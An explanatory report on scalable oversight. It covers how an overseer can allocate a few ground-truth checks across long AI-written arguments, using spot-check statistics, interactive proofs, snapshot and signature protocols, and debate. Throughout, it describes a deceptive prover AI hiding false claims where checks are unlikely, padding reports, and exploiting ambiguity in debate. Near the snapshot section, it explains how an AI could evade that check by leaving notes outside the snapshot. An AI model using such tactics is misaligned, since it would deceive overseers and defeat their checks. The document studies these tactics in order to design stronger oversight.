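# How to spend a few ground-truth checks on AI arguments that cannot be checked in full

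## Many claims and few checks

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can judge the work of AI systems when they cannot examine all of it. Much of that work consists of arguments, such as research reports, mathematical proofs, code reviews and cases for one policy over another. A single argument may rest on hundreds or thousands of separate claims. The overseer, who must accept or reject the argument, has the time and money to test only a few of them against ground truth, by repeating an experiment, running a tool, opening a cited source or paying a specialist to look. Each test is called a check, and the number of checks the overseer can make is the budget.

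An AI research report might contain 1,000 claims and end in a recommendation, while its overseer can check only ten of them. These round numbers are plausible. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single AI-written research report may contain hundreds of claims and that one claim can take hours to verify. At two hours each, checking 1,000 claims would take a working year. The AI system described in *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reads about 1,500 papers and runs about 42,000 lines of code before it writes up its findings in three or four reports.

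An overseer who can check only ten of 1,000 claims has to work out whether ten checks are enough, which claims to test, and what the results imply about the other 990.

### What ten random checks can catch

Suppose a fraction e of the claims is false and the overseer draws claims at random, which makes each check a spot check. A single draw lands on a true claim with probability 1 − e. If the draws are independent, all k of them land on true claims with probability (1 − e)^k, so the chance of hitting at least one false claim is

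1 − (1 − e)^k.

If 5% of an argument's 1,000 claims are false, ten random checks have about a 40% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95^10). If only one claim is false, the chance is 1%.

Solving for k gives k = log(1 − p) / log(1 − e), the number of checks needed to catch at least one error with probability p. Inspectors in other fields have long used this formula. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, explains it step by step and is the source of the right-hand column here.

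| Share of claims that are false | Chance that ten checks hit one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

The last figure exceeds the number of claims in the report because the formula allows the same claim to be drawn twice. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses the exact formula for draws without repetition. If f of the n claims are false, the probability that b checks miss them all is C(n − f, b) / C(n, b), where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from n. For one false claim in 1,000, this gives 950 checks, so the overseer must still read nearly everything.

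Spot checks are therefore least likely to find errors in the most accurate reports. Expert scientists who examined 102 statements from three Kosmos reports found 79.4% of them accurate. At that error rate, ten random checks would find at least one error about 90% of the time. Error rates can be much lower, at least for claims that are taken or calculated from company filings. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared 77,272 claims from 1,440 memos about public companies, written by four AI agents, with the official filings that the agents had used. The filings contradicted between 1.17% and 1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent. In a 1,000-claim report with error rates in that range, ten random checks would find an error only 11% to 16% of the time, even though the report would contain a dozen or more.

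### What a pass or a failure means

Bańka and Chudziak use Bayes' rule to calculate how much more the overseer should trust a report after all ten checks pass. The probability that the report has no false claims rises from p, the overseer's prior, to p / (p + (1 − p)q), where q is the probability that a flawed report passes all ten checks. An overseer who starts at 50% ends at about 63% if a flawed report would contain 50 false claims, but at only 50.3% if it would contain one.

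A fixed number of checks also catches fewer flawed reports as reports get longer. Bańka and Chudziak assembled artificial documents from the labeled claims of a fact-checking dataset, put two false claims in each flawed document, and ran five random checks per document. Flawed documents passed 22% of the time when they had 10 claims and 88% of the time when they had 80. Confidence that a passing document was sound fell from 82% to 53%. The dataset's own labels served as a perfect checker, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how well the checks would work on real reports. A prover could pad a flawed report with true claims, which would make it more likely to pass and make a pass weaker evidence that the report is sound. Starting from even odds that a report is sound or has two false claims, an overseer must check half the claims to be 80% confident that it is sound,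 which means 5 of 10, 40 of 80, or 500 of 1,000.

A failed check establishes that at least one claim is false, but what it implies about the other claims depends on how errors cluster. Luo and colleagues found at least one contradicted claim in 37% to 41% of the memos. Codex, the OpenAI agent in the study, made 63 claims per memo with a 1.77% error rate. If its errors had been independent, about 68% of its memos would have contained at least one. Only 37% did, and those memos contained three contradicted claims on average, compared with about one and a half in the other agents' flawed memos. One failure in a Codex memo is therefore a good reason to look for more.

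An argument can also contain false claims and still reach a true conclusion. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) gives an example from a logic exercise about whether a ship, the TS Leda, was Norwegian. An AI read "some quiet ships have powerful turbines" as if it covered the Leda, then based a second wrong step on that mistake. Its answer was still right, because one of the given facts was that the Leda was Norwegian, and that fact didn't depend on either step.

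The opposite case, in which the details are right but the conclusions are not, is more worrying for an overseer with ten checks. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a group of AI agents that write scientific papers, human raters audited five finished papers. The numbers were almost always right. The remaining errors were sentences that claimed a result for more methods or settings than the study had tried. The pattern was similar for Kosmos, where experts could reproduce 85.5% of the statements from data analysis but judged only 57.9% of the statements that combined findings to be accurate. An overseer who used all ten checks on figures and citations could pass a report whose recommendation does not follow from them. Even a report with no false sentences may mislead, because the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it (*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*,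 2026).

The overseer learns about one claim from each check, and to judge the conclusion they also need to know how it depends on its claims. A few wrong measurements hardly matter when a recommendation rests on a thousand that all point the same way (theorists call this robustness), but a single error in a chain of a thousand deductions may leave the recommendation unsupported.

### Honest errors and hidden ones

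The discussion so far assumes that errors are accidental. An AI trying to get its report accepted might instead put a false claim where a check is unlikely. Suppose the overseer usually checks claims with a linked source, which takes five minutes, and skips claims that would take a week in a laboratory to check. Ten passed checks would then be good evidence about the linked claims but almost none about the laboratory claims.

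Financial auditors make the same distinction. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which covers fraud in company accounts, separates error from fraud by intent alone. It warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, and that procedures that work against error may fail against fraud. Managers can often manipulate the records that the auditor will inspect. An AI that writes both the report and its supporting files has a comparable advantage.

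Random selection removes part of this advantage. A prover who cannot predict which claims will be checked gains nothing by choosing where to put its errors, so the catch probability above holds wherever they are. But the prover still gains by lying rarely, because a single false claim can be enough to support a wrong conclusion, and ten random checks miss it 99 times in 100. The overseer can aim checks at the claims that matter most, or make the penalty for a caught lie large enough to deter lying, but each approach has its own difficulties.

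### Provers, overseers and oracles

Much of the vocabulary comes from interactive proofs, a field of theoretical computer science that dates from the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. In this report, the prover is the AI making the argument, whether it is lying, mistaken or neither, and the verifier is the overseer.

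A good protocol needs two guarantees, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the overseer accepts a true claim with high probability when the prover defends it honestly. Soundness means that the overseer rejects a false claim with high probability, however the prover behaves. Either guarantee is easy to get without the other, because an overseer who accepts everything has perfect completeness and one who rejects everything has perfect soundness.

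*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) illustrates soundness with a conference schedule that an AI declares free of conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and the organizer tests one at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever the AI says in its defense. Likewise, if the 1,000-claim report contains an error, each random check has at least a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

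Zhang and colleagues also allow for human mistakes, which means extra checks strengthen one guarantee and weaken the other. Each check makes it harder for a false claim to get through but also adds a chance of rejecting a true one. If the overseer wrongly fails a true claim 2% of the time and rejects the report at the first failure, ten checks would reject 18% of flawless reports, and 59 checks would reject 70%. Failing to spot false claims weakens soundness. If a check exposes a false claim only 60% of the time, ten checks on a report with a 5% error rate have a 26% chance of catching an error, instead of 40%.

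Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to judge claims from the specialists' own fields, with known-answer items hidden among them. The specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden items right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of judging evidence that AI agents had presented against the existing verdicts. Treating an expert's check as "ground truth" is therefore an idealization, and one thorough check may be more useful than two quick ones.

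In mathematical models, the idealized source of ground truth is usually called an oracle. It answers one question per query, and nobody can inspect its inner workings. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the oracle may stand for human judgment or for a database such as the web. If it stands for human judgment, a protocol that needs few oracle queries needs few human judgments.

The experiments repeatedly use two arrangements for questioning the AI, debate and consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) describes debate as two AIs arguing for opposing answers before a judge (the overseer), who picks one. In consultancy, a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, while the judge questions it. Researchers compare debate with consultancy to measure what the second AI adds. Debate appeals to an overseer with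 few checks because an opponent who knows where the report is wrong can point to the error. Some versions add cross-examination, which lets one side make the other commit to a specific claim.

### Expensive rather than impossible

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2024 forum post, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, that the more central problem in scalable oversight is that AIs will take too many actions for people to study each one, even though people could eventually understand any one of them. Discussions of the subject often start from an AI so capable that no human could understand what it is doing, a case he considers less central. Because the developer has to set a budget per action, that budget determines how subtle a fault the overseer can find. Better techniques make oversight more accurate for the same money.

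The discussion under the post gives the example of an AI that fixes a bug in a large code base and submits the change. A competent engineer can read the code, the tests and the full record of what the AI did, and judge whether the change is good or opens a security hole, but there isn't enough reviewer time to do this for every change. Chen and colleagues make the same point with a long legal contract, which a lawyer could read carefully, but not each time a developer needs another training example.

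The budget of ten checks can be seen as a choice. Shlegeris suggested that if large models learn more from each human judgment, developers might do best to buy far fewer judgments and spend far more on each. He also separated throughput from latency. An overseer may be able to run enough checks but still get the results too late, while the AI sits idle or its training moves on.

Shlegeris granted that the cost view has a limit, because some actions are so subtle that overseeing one would use up the project's whole budget. At that point, oversight is practically impossible. People disagree about how soon AI will get there. Shlegeris had in mind early transformative systems not much smarter than people. Geoffrey Irving, a co-founder of the alignment research organization Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that he expects a sharp change once AI passes the level at which humans can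 reliably supervise it. The cost view seems right for the research report, since somebody could settle most of the 1,000 claims in hours or weeks.

### Four kinds of evidence

Proofs, game-theoretic models, statistical methods and experiments can all inform how to spend the ten checks, but they support different kinds of conclusions. A proof about a protocol can cover every strategy available to a prover, including those nobody has thought of, but only under the proof's assumptions. For example, the guarantees of Zhang and colleagues depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human makes a mistake, and anyone applying them has to supply both numbers.

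In a game model, the analyst specifies what the prover wants and works out how it would respond to a given checking policy. This can show whether a penalty would remove the incentive to lie. The answer may depend on the assumed payoffs, and it is hard to know what payoffs describe a trained AI. Statistical methods don't need assumptions about motives as long as the overseer draws the checks at random. But they treat claims as interchangeable unless someone specifies which matter more, and they cannot detect a fault that no check would reveal.

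Experiments can test real judges and real AIs, mistakes included, but only those that already exist. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used a second AI as the overseer, so they did not measure how reliably people check. Irving objects that current models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns of adversarial back-and-forth, whereas people can debate for hours, and he expects a much stronger AI to be able to do the same. He sees theory and carefully designed small experiments as ways to study that stronger AI before it arrives. Yet one of the hardest problems for debate was found in an experiment at OpenAI, where Beth Barnes had people argue over physics questions before a judge who did not know the answers. The dishonest side could win with a complicated argument whose flaw neither debater could find.

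## Proofs about a single untrusted AI: when random checks are enough

Debate relies on a second AI that is as capable as the first and argues for the truth. An overseer who can't count on such an opponent has only one untrusted AI to question. If that AI makes 1,000 claims and one is false, ten random checks will almost always miss it. Complexity theorists have worked out when a few random checks are still enough, which depends mostly on how many claims the AI would have to falsify to change the conclusion.

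### A computation with an oracle inside

Chen and colleagues model an argument as a circuit, a diagram in which simple logical gates (AND, OR and NOT) combine the bits of an input into a final yes or no. Special oracle gates send a question to the oracle and pass on its answer. For the 1,000-claim report, the question might be whether a cited source supports a sentence, and the ordinary gates would combine the answers into the recommendation. The prover runs the whole computation, gets an answer at every oracle gate and announces the result. The overseer knows the circuit but can make only a few oracle queries, each of which is a check.

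A protocol "relativizes" if its guarantees hold whatever the oracle is. Some of the best-known results about interactive proofs do not relativize. One is the 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE, which shows that a weak verifier can question one untrusted prover and so check any computation that uses a modest amount of memory, even one that would take far too long to run. The protocol translates every step of the computation into algebra, so each step needs a precise mathematical definition. Nobody can write down the equations for a lawyer's judgment that a clause is fair, so a protocol that involves such a judgment has to treat it as an oracle, a box that takes questions and returns answers. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore holds that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues,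 2026) gives as a further reason that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have.

### Why some arguments need every check

No relativizing protocol can reduce the number of checks needed for every argument. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* for the random oracle model (ROM), where the oracle's answers are random but fixed. For some computations of t steps, no overseer can verify the result with a number of oracle queries that grows more slowly than t. Running the computation directly takes about t queries, so the prover's help reduces the number of queries by at most a constant factor. The result holds even if the prover and overseer exchange many rounds of messages, the overseer has far more computing time than the computation itself takes, and the prover can make only a limited number of queries.

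The reason is clearest in a computation where every answer matters. Suppose the oracle gives 1,000 random yes-or-no answers and the conclusion is "true" if the number of yeses is even. Changing any one answer flips the conclusion. If the correct conclusion is "false", a cheating prover can pick one question at random, pretend the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise behave exactly as an honest prover would if the oracle had given that answer.

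The overseer has to accept an honest prover in the world where that answer is the opposite. The two worlds look identical unless the overseer checks the altered question. The prover's messages don't reveal which question that is, because in the altered world its answer is no different from the other 999. Ten checks include it 1% of the time. To be right 99% of the time about both true and false conclusions, the overseer would need to check at least 980 answers.

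### Conclusions that survive some errors

The theorem does not rule out protocols that assume something about the argument. Chen and colleagues assume robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

Suppose the prover supplies a full list of answers that leads to a false conclusion. If at most a fraction ε of those answers were wrong, robustness would guarantee the correct conclusion, so more than a fraction ε must be wrong. By the spot-check formula, k random checks miss all the wrong answers with probability at most (1 − ε)^k, which is less than e^(−εk). This bound is about 14% with 2/ε checks and about 5% with 3/ε checks.

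The formula does not depend on the length of the argument. If ε is 5%, about 60 checks give a 95% chance of catching a false conclusion, whether the argument has 1,000 answers or a million. A lying prover can no longer reach a false conclusion with one false claim. It has to tell so many lies that random checks are likely to find one. To get the same 95% chance from ten checks, an overseer needs an argument whose conclusion holds even if about 26% of the answers are wrong.

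An overseer with plenty of computing time can apply this result simply. The prover provides its complete list of answers, the overseer's computer reruns the circuit on the list to confirm that it leads to the stated conclusion, and the overseer checks a random sample of the answers. Most of the machinery in the published protocols lets the overseer avoid reading the list. Avoiding that work matters if the computation has millions of steps, or if a developer wants to verify a computation for every training example.

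### Holding the prover to its answers

If the overseer asks only for the entries it wants to check, the prover can make up the rest of the list, or change it to suit the questions. It has to commit to the list first. The cheapest protocol for robust computations in Chen and colleagues' paper does this with cryptography:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every question and answer. It condenses the record with a hash tree. A hash function turns each entry into a short fingerprint, then turns pairs of fingerprints into new ones until a single fingerprint, the root, is left. The prover sends the root.
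2. The prover shows that it knows a list that matches the root and leads to the stated conclusion. A protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992 does this with a very short exchange, however long the list is.
3. The overseer picks 2/ε positions at random. The prover reveals those entries, with the fingerprints that connect each one to the root.
4. The overseer verifies the connections, puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

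The prover could change an entry after sending the root only by finding two inputs with the same fingerprint, which a good hash function makes infeasible. The random sample then misses the false answers at most 14% of the time. Chen and colleagues round the total error up to one half, and the overseer can lower the error by repeating the protocol.

Hash functions only stop provers with limited computing power, but Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against any prover. These use an interactive proof of proximity, in which reading a few positions of a long document makes the overseer confident that the document is close to a valid one. Here the document is the list of questions and answers. The overseer asks the prover for the entries it wants to read and puts those questions to the oracle. The prover must also show that they are the circuit's actual questions. This step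 is routine if every question depends only on the input, because it then doesn't involve the oracle.

Checking becomes harder when questions depend on earlier answers, as when a chemist chooses the next compound to test after seeing the last result. To confirm that a later question was correct, the overseer needs the earlier answers, which also came from the prover. A proof of proximity guarantees only that some list of answers close to the true one leads to that question. There may be many such lists, and the prover could choose among them after learning which positions the overseer wants to read.

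Chen and colleagues solve this with checksums. They sort the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels, and the prover first sends a checksum for each level. An error-correcting code ensures that different lists close to the same list have different checksums, so at most one of them can match the checksum the prover sent. The overseer then works from the last level back to the first, checking a proof of proximity for each level that must also match the checksums.

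The table lists the resources each protocol needs, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. The input has length n. The circuit has ℓ oracle gates in d levels, and its longest path has length D. In the protocols that are sound against any prover, the overseer accepts a false conclusion with probability at most 2^(−σ), where the overseer chooses σ.

| Protocol | Checks | Rounds | Overseer's computing time | Sound against |
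|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | σ/ε | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Any prover |
| Robust, dependent questions | σd/ε | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Any prover |
| Robust, with hash tree | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + n | Provers with limited computing power |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | log n | n | Provers with limited computing power |

Soundness against any prover takes a lot of computing time. With 1,000 oracle gates, ε at 10% and D at 20, the term εℓD is 2,000, twice the number of answers. The extra computing may still be worthwhile if each check takes an hour of a specialist's time.

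### One check for an algebraic oracle

The low-degree protocol assumes that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, so it doesn't need a robust argument. The overseer can rely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most k agree at no more than k points. If k is 10,000 and the overseer picks a point at random from a trillion, the chance of missing a difference is at most 1 in 100 million.

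The prover encodes its questions in a polynomial G and its answers in a polynomial F, commits to both, and shows that these answers lead to the stated conclusion. The overseer picks a random point u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and asks the oracle one question, G(u). If even one answer in a million is false, F differs from the polynomial that encodes the true answers, and the two almost certainly disagree at u.

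However, G(u) is usually not a question the circuit asked, and it may not correspond to any real question, so a human expert could not answer it. A database can work as the oracle, because standard techniques extend it to a polynomial with a value at every point. But each value generally depends on every entry, so someone the overseer trusts has to hold the whole database and compute the value. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step toward handling oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

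### Restoring the AI to a saved state

An overseer who controls the computer that runs the AI can hold the AI to its answers without cryptography. In Guan and colleagues' protocol, the overseer saves a snapshot of the AI just after it has worked out its answers. To read each entry, the overseer restores this snapshot and asks for that entry alone. The AI has no memory of the other requests, so its reply about entry 17 can't depend on whether the overseer also asked about entry 400. Its possible replies are therefore fixed, as if it had written them all down in advance.

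The AI encodes the record of its computation with an error-correcting code, so the overseer can confirm that the recorded answers lead to the conclusion by reading only a few symbols. The overseer then samples about 1.8/ε oracle gates, recovers the question and answer at each, and checks those answers against the oracle. The overseer accepts a false conclusion at most a third of the time, and each repetition from the initial snapshot cuts this risk by two-thirds.

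The overseer's computing time depends mainly on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output. For a general circuit, this excludes a preprocessing step in which the overseer reads the whole circuit and stores an encoded version. Preprocessing adds little time per input if the overseer reuses the circuit for many inputs, as a developer might during training. For a single research report with its own pattern of reasoning, it could take as long as reading the full argument.

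Guan and colleagues see avoiding cryptographic assumptions as an advantage because AI is casting doubt on such assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026 that, if correct, refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Those results would also give a faster algorithm for the mathematical problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. Avoiding cryptography also saves time. Flock, a leading proof system for ordinary computations, uses cryptographic commitments. When Guan and colleagues replaced these with snapshots and used the lower security settings that snapshots allow, the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster.

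The guarantee fails if the AI can store information outside the snapshot. For example, an agent that can write to a shared file or post to a website could leave notes to read after it is restored. The snapshot also has to include the AI's source of randomness. Guan and colleagues don't count the work of saving and restoring, although every restoration of a real model means copying its state.

### A test with handwritten digits

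Guan and colleagues tried their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six visible pixels, modeled on the judge in a 2018 debate game. It correctly identified the digit in 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The circuit ran the classifier on many random views of one image and output "yes" if the classifier chose a given digit for more than half of them. Guan and colleagues increased the number of views from 256 to 2^26, or about 67 million, and set the chance of accepting a wrong answer at 2^(−40), about one in a trillion.

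| Views in the circuit | Median checks | Time to run the circuit directly | Overseer's time, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 |
| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 |

The number of checks hardly changed because robustness stayed nearly constant. The median circuit could tolerate errors in 30% to 32% of its answers at every size. With ε at 31%, about 77 checks bring (1 − ε)^k down to the level Guan and colleagues needed. With ε at 1%, it would take about 2,800 checks.

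The overseer's computing time rose from 0.45 to 1.9 milliseconds and became shorter than direct evaluation at about seven million views. This comparison favors direct evaluation, because the classifier's answers were already in a table and each lookup took a fraction of a nanosecond. With a slow or expensive oracle, the savings would begin at a much smaller size. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation on the larger circuits, or 0.9 seconds for the largest.

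The experiment confirms the predicted resource use but gives little evidence about how many real tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues used the first 50 images whose 256-view circuits gave the right digit and could tolerate errors in at least an eighth of the answers. They also point out that, for a simple majority vote, the overseer could have sampled about as many views itself without the prover. The protocol is useful for circuits that process the answers further or choose later questions based on earlier ones, but the test circuits did neither.

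### Which real arguments are robust?

Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. For some simple kinds of argument, we can work this out by counting.

An argument that rests on a majority or an average is robust if the margin is wide. Suppose 650 of 1,000 independent measurements favor a drug, and the conclusion needs more than 500. The conclusion holds despite any 149 errors, so ε is about 15% and 19 checks give a 95% chance of catching a false conclusion. If only 510 measurements favor the drug, the conclusion holds despite any nine errors, and the overseer needs more than 300 checks. The overseer can calculate the margin from the prover's list, because if the list shows 650 favorable results and the true number is 500 or fewer, at least 150 entries must be false.

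A chain of 1,000 deductions has no such margin, because one false step breaks it. Guan and colleagues' definition is slightly less strict, because it requires robustness only for the input at hand. If 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, the prover has to lie about all of them, and about 30 checks will probably expose it. But there is no such protection when only one step is false.

Investigations in which each result determines the next question can be just as fragile. Under the definition of robustness, an answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the prover actually asked. One early false answer could therefore change the questions that follow, even if every later answer is correct. If that changes the conclusion, the investigation isn't robust.

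Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well against accidental errors, but much less well against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose five people judge each step of the 1,000-step chain and the majority decides. The prover can then overturn a step by falsifying three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06%, compared with one in 1,000, or 0.1%, when each step had a single answer. The overseer therefore needs more checks.

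Redundancy helps more if it replaces one long chain with many short ones. If 200 independent lines of evidence with five steps each support the same conclusion, and the majority decides, the prover has to break 100 of them to remove the majority. That means falsifying one step in each, or 10% of the 1,000 steps, so about 30 checks are enough. A recommendation that follows from many separate short studies therefore takes far fewer checks to verify than one that follows from a single long derivation. Counting errors this way is still crude. A finer measure, fractional block sensitivity, accounts for which groups of answers can flip the conclusion.

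No general method can make every argument robust with a reasonable amount of work. If one existed, an overseer could apply it to any computation and then use random checks, which would contradict Barbara and colleagues' theorem. Redundancy has to come from a fact about the subject, such as that two instruments measure the same quantity.

The overseer also needs an exact description of how the conclusion depends on the answers. This requirement may be harder to meet than robustness, because a research report in ordinary prose does not include such a description. Chen and colleagues list verification without one as an open problem.

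The protocols also assume that an honest prover can query the oracle as often as it likes. If the oracle is a person, the AI will usually have to predict the answers instead. If 1% of its predictions are wrong, an overseer who makes 76 checks and rejects at the first mismatch would reject an honest AI 53% of the time, even if the person never makes a mistake. The overseer could tolerate a few mismatches, as long as their share stayed well below ε, but would need more checks to distinguish an honest AI from a dishonest one.

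### Answers that come with a signature

Signed answers offer a way to verify arguments that aren't robust, including long chains of deductions. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) have the oracle digitally sign each answer. The signature covers the question and the answer together, so the prover can't reuse it for a different question. Anyone with the oracle's public key can check the signature without asking the oracle again.

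The prover runs the computation and keeps every question, answer and signature. In the simplest version, it hands over this record, and the overseer's computer verifies the signatures and reruns the reasoning. To support a false conclusion, the prover would have to forge at least one signature. The overseer makes no oracle queries of its own, no matter how fragile the argument is. In the full version, the prover instead gives a short cryptographic proof that it has a valid record, so the overseer doesn't have to read the record.

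That proof can also keep the record secret, which was the main purpose of the work. A company might want to show that a new molecule passes a safety test without revealing its structure. Without signatures, the overseer can confirm a result only by repeating the query, which requires knowing the structure. Chiesa and colleagues proved that no protocol can avoid this problem for every computation, and that adding an opponent, as in debate, doesn't help.

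Signatures require trusting the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key private. The signer could be a physician who signs medical judgments, a laboratory that signs its test results, or secure hardware that runs a database or an AI model and signs the output. A signature proves only where an answer came from, so a laboratory with a faulty instrument would produce valid signatures on wrong results.

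Somebody also has to obtain each answer once, so signing saves no work on the first report, only on later arguments that use the same evidence. If earlier projects have already obtained signed answers to 990 of the 1,000 questions in a new report, an overseer who trusts the signers can use its ten checks on the other ten.

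## Proofs about two opposed AIs: checking only the disputed step

When a conclusion depends on whether the number of yeses among 1,000 answers is even, an overseer with one untrusted AI has to check nearly all the answers. Adding an honest second AI as an opponent reduces this to one check. The first AI writes down all 1,000 answers, the second names one it believes is false, and the overseer checks that answer. The first AI loses if the answer is false, and wins if it is true or if the second AI names nothing.

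Checking only the disputed step works for fragile arguments as well as robust ones, because the opponent searches for a false answer instead of the overseer sampling answers at random. But the opponent has to find the false answer, and the first AI must not be able to change what an answer meant after the opponent has picked it. Researchers use "cross-examination" for two different rules. In one, a debater questions a separate copy of its opponent, which makes it harder for the opponent to shift its definitions. In the other, one debater writes out every step and the other points to the step the overseer should check.

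### Human debates at OpenAI

The rule about copies grew out of experiments with people. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which two people who understood a physics problem stood in for the AIs. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one, while a judge who found the problem confusing tried to tell which of them was honest. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics* and required careful thinking about concepts but little mathematics. One asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

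At first the debaters exchanged free-form statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to have crowdworkers judge large numbers of transcripts. Because the crowdworkers rushed, the team then tried smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or answered with questions of their own. Some broke the problem down in a misleading way, so that each of their claims was true but the claims together led to the wrong answer.

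The team responded by making the debates recursive. Each debater supported a position with a few short claims and objected to the other's claims, and the next round focused on a single disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. But each argument was limited to 250 characters, so debaters could not define their terms precisely, and the dishonest side took advantage of the ambiguity.

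One debate was about an iceberg with air trapped inside, floating in a tub of water. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and air together. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but the overflow depends on how much the ice and air displace together, which doesn't increase. The debater could defend each half of the argument with whichever meaning made it true. The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge, but this did not work reliably in so little space.

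### Questioning a copy

Under the new rule, a debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, such as just after the opponent made a claim. The copy has no access to anything said later, so it can't adapt its answer to the attack. The debater can ask the same question several times and quote one of the answers to the judge.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with a false claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The dishonest debater counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", which works only if 5 is counted twice. When the honest debater asks a copy what "between" means, the copy says greater than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 fits that definition, so the honest debater attacks the second count. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead, because the two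 ranges would have overlapped. If the copies disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team designed substitutes. In one, which they had not yet tested, each side has two people, and a partner who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the same question. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples but give no accuracy figures for it. The trials are therefore better evidence of how free-form debate fails than of how well the new rule works.

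An overseer can easily copy an AI by running a second instance or deleting the later messages from its context. Guan and colleagues' snapshots apply the same idea to a single AI. In theory, copies also extend the problems that formal debate can settle from PSPACE, which need only a modest amount of memory, to NEXP, where even writing down a solution may take exponentially long. A copy can answer a question about any one bit of an enormous object, which commits the debater to the whole object without anyone writing it down.

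The theoretical gain assumes debaters that can handle such objects and predict each other's answers, which would be hard for a real AI. Training could also be a problem, because the rule rewards a debater for coordinating with some copies of itself while staying unpredictable to others. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, meaning no stable set of strategies for training to settle on.

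### Reading 23 bits of a million-gate computation

The other form of cross-examination assumes that every step already has a fixed meaning. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of such a debate the overseer has to read.

In this model, the question is a function f that gives 0 or 1 for any input of n bits. Both debaters know the input. One argues for 0 and the other for 1, and they take turns adding bits to a transcript. The overseer can read any bit of the input or the transcript, choosing each one after seeing the last. Each bit it reads counts as a query, but unread bits don't count, however long the transcript is. The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of queries that always lets the debater arguing for the correct value win, whatever the other debater does.

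Suppose a circuit of s two-input gates computes f. Alice argues that the output is 0 and Bob that it is 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her list or names a gate whose value he says doesn't follow from its inputs. The overseer reads the gate's number from Bob's message, reads the values of that gate and its inputs, and checks them against the gate's rule. Bob wins if the values break the rule, or if he named the final gate and Alice's value for it is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

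If the true output is 0, Alice can write the true values, and Bob has no error to point to. If the true output is 1, a list that obeys every gate's rule must end in 1, so a list that ends in 0 breaks the rule at some gate, and Bob can point to that gate. The overseer reads log₂(s) bits to identify the gate among s gates and three more for the values, so log₂(s) + 3 queries are enough.

A circuit with 2^20 gates (about a million) needs 20 + 3 = 23 queries. Doubling the circuit adds one query, so a trillion gates need about 43. The overseer uses 20 of the 23 queries only to read the location of the disputed step, like a line number, and not to check ground truth. The other three test that step, and they involve the original input only if the step uses it directly.

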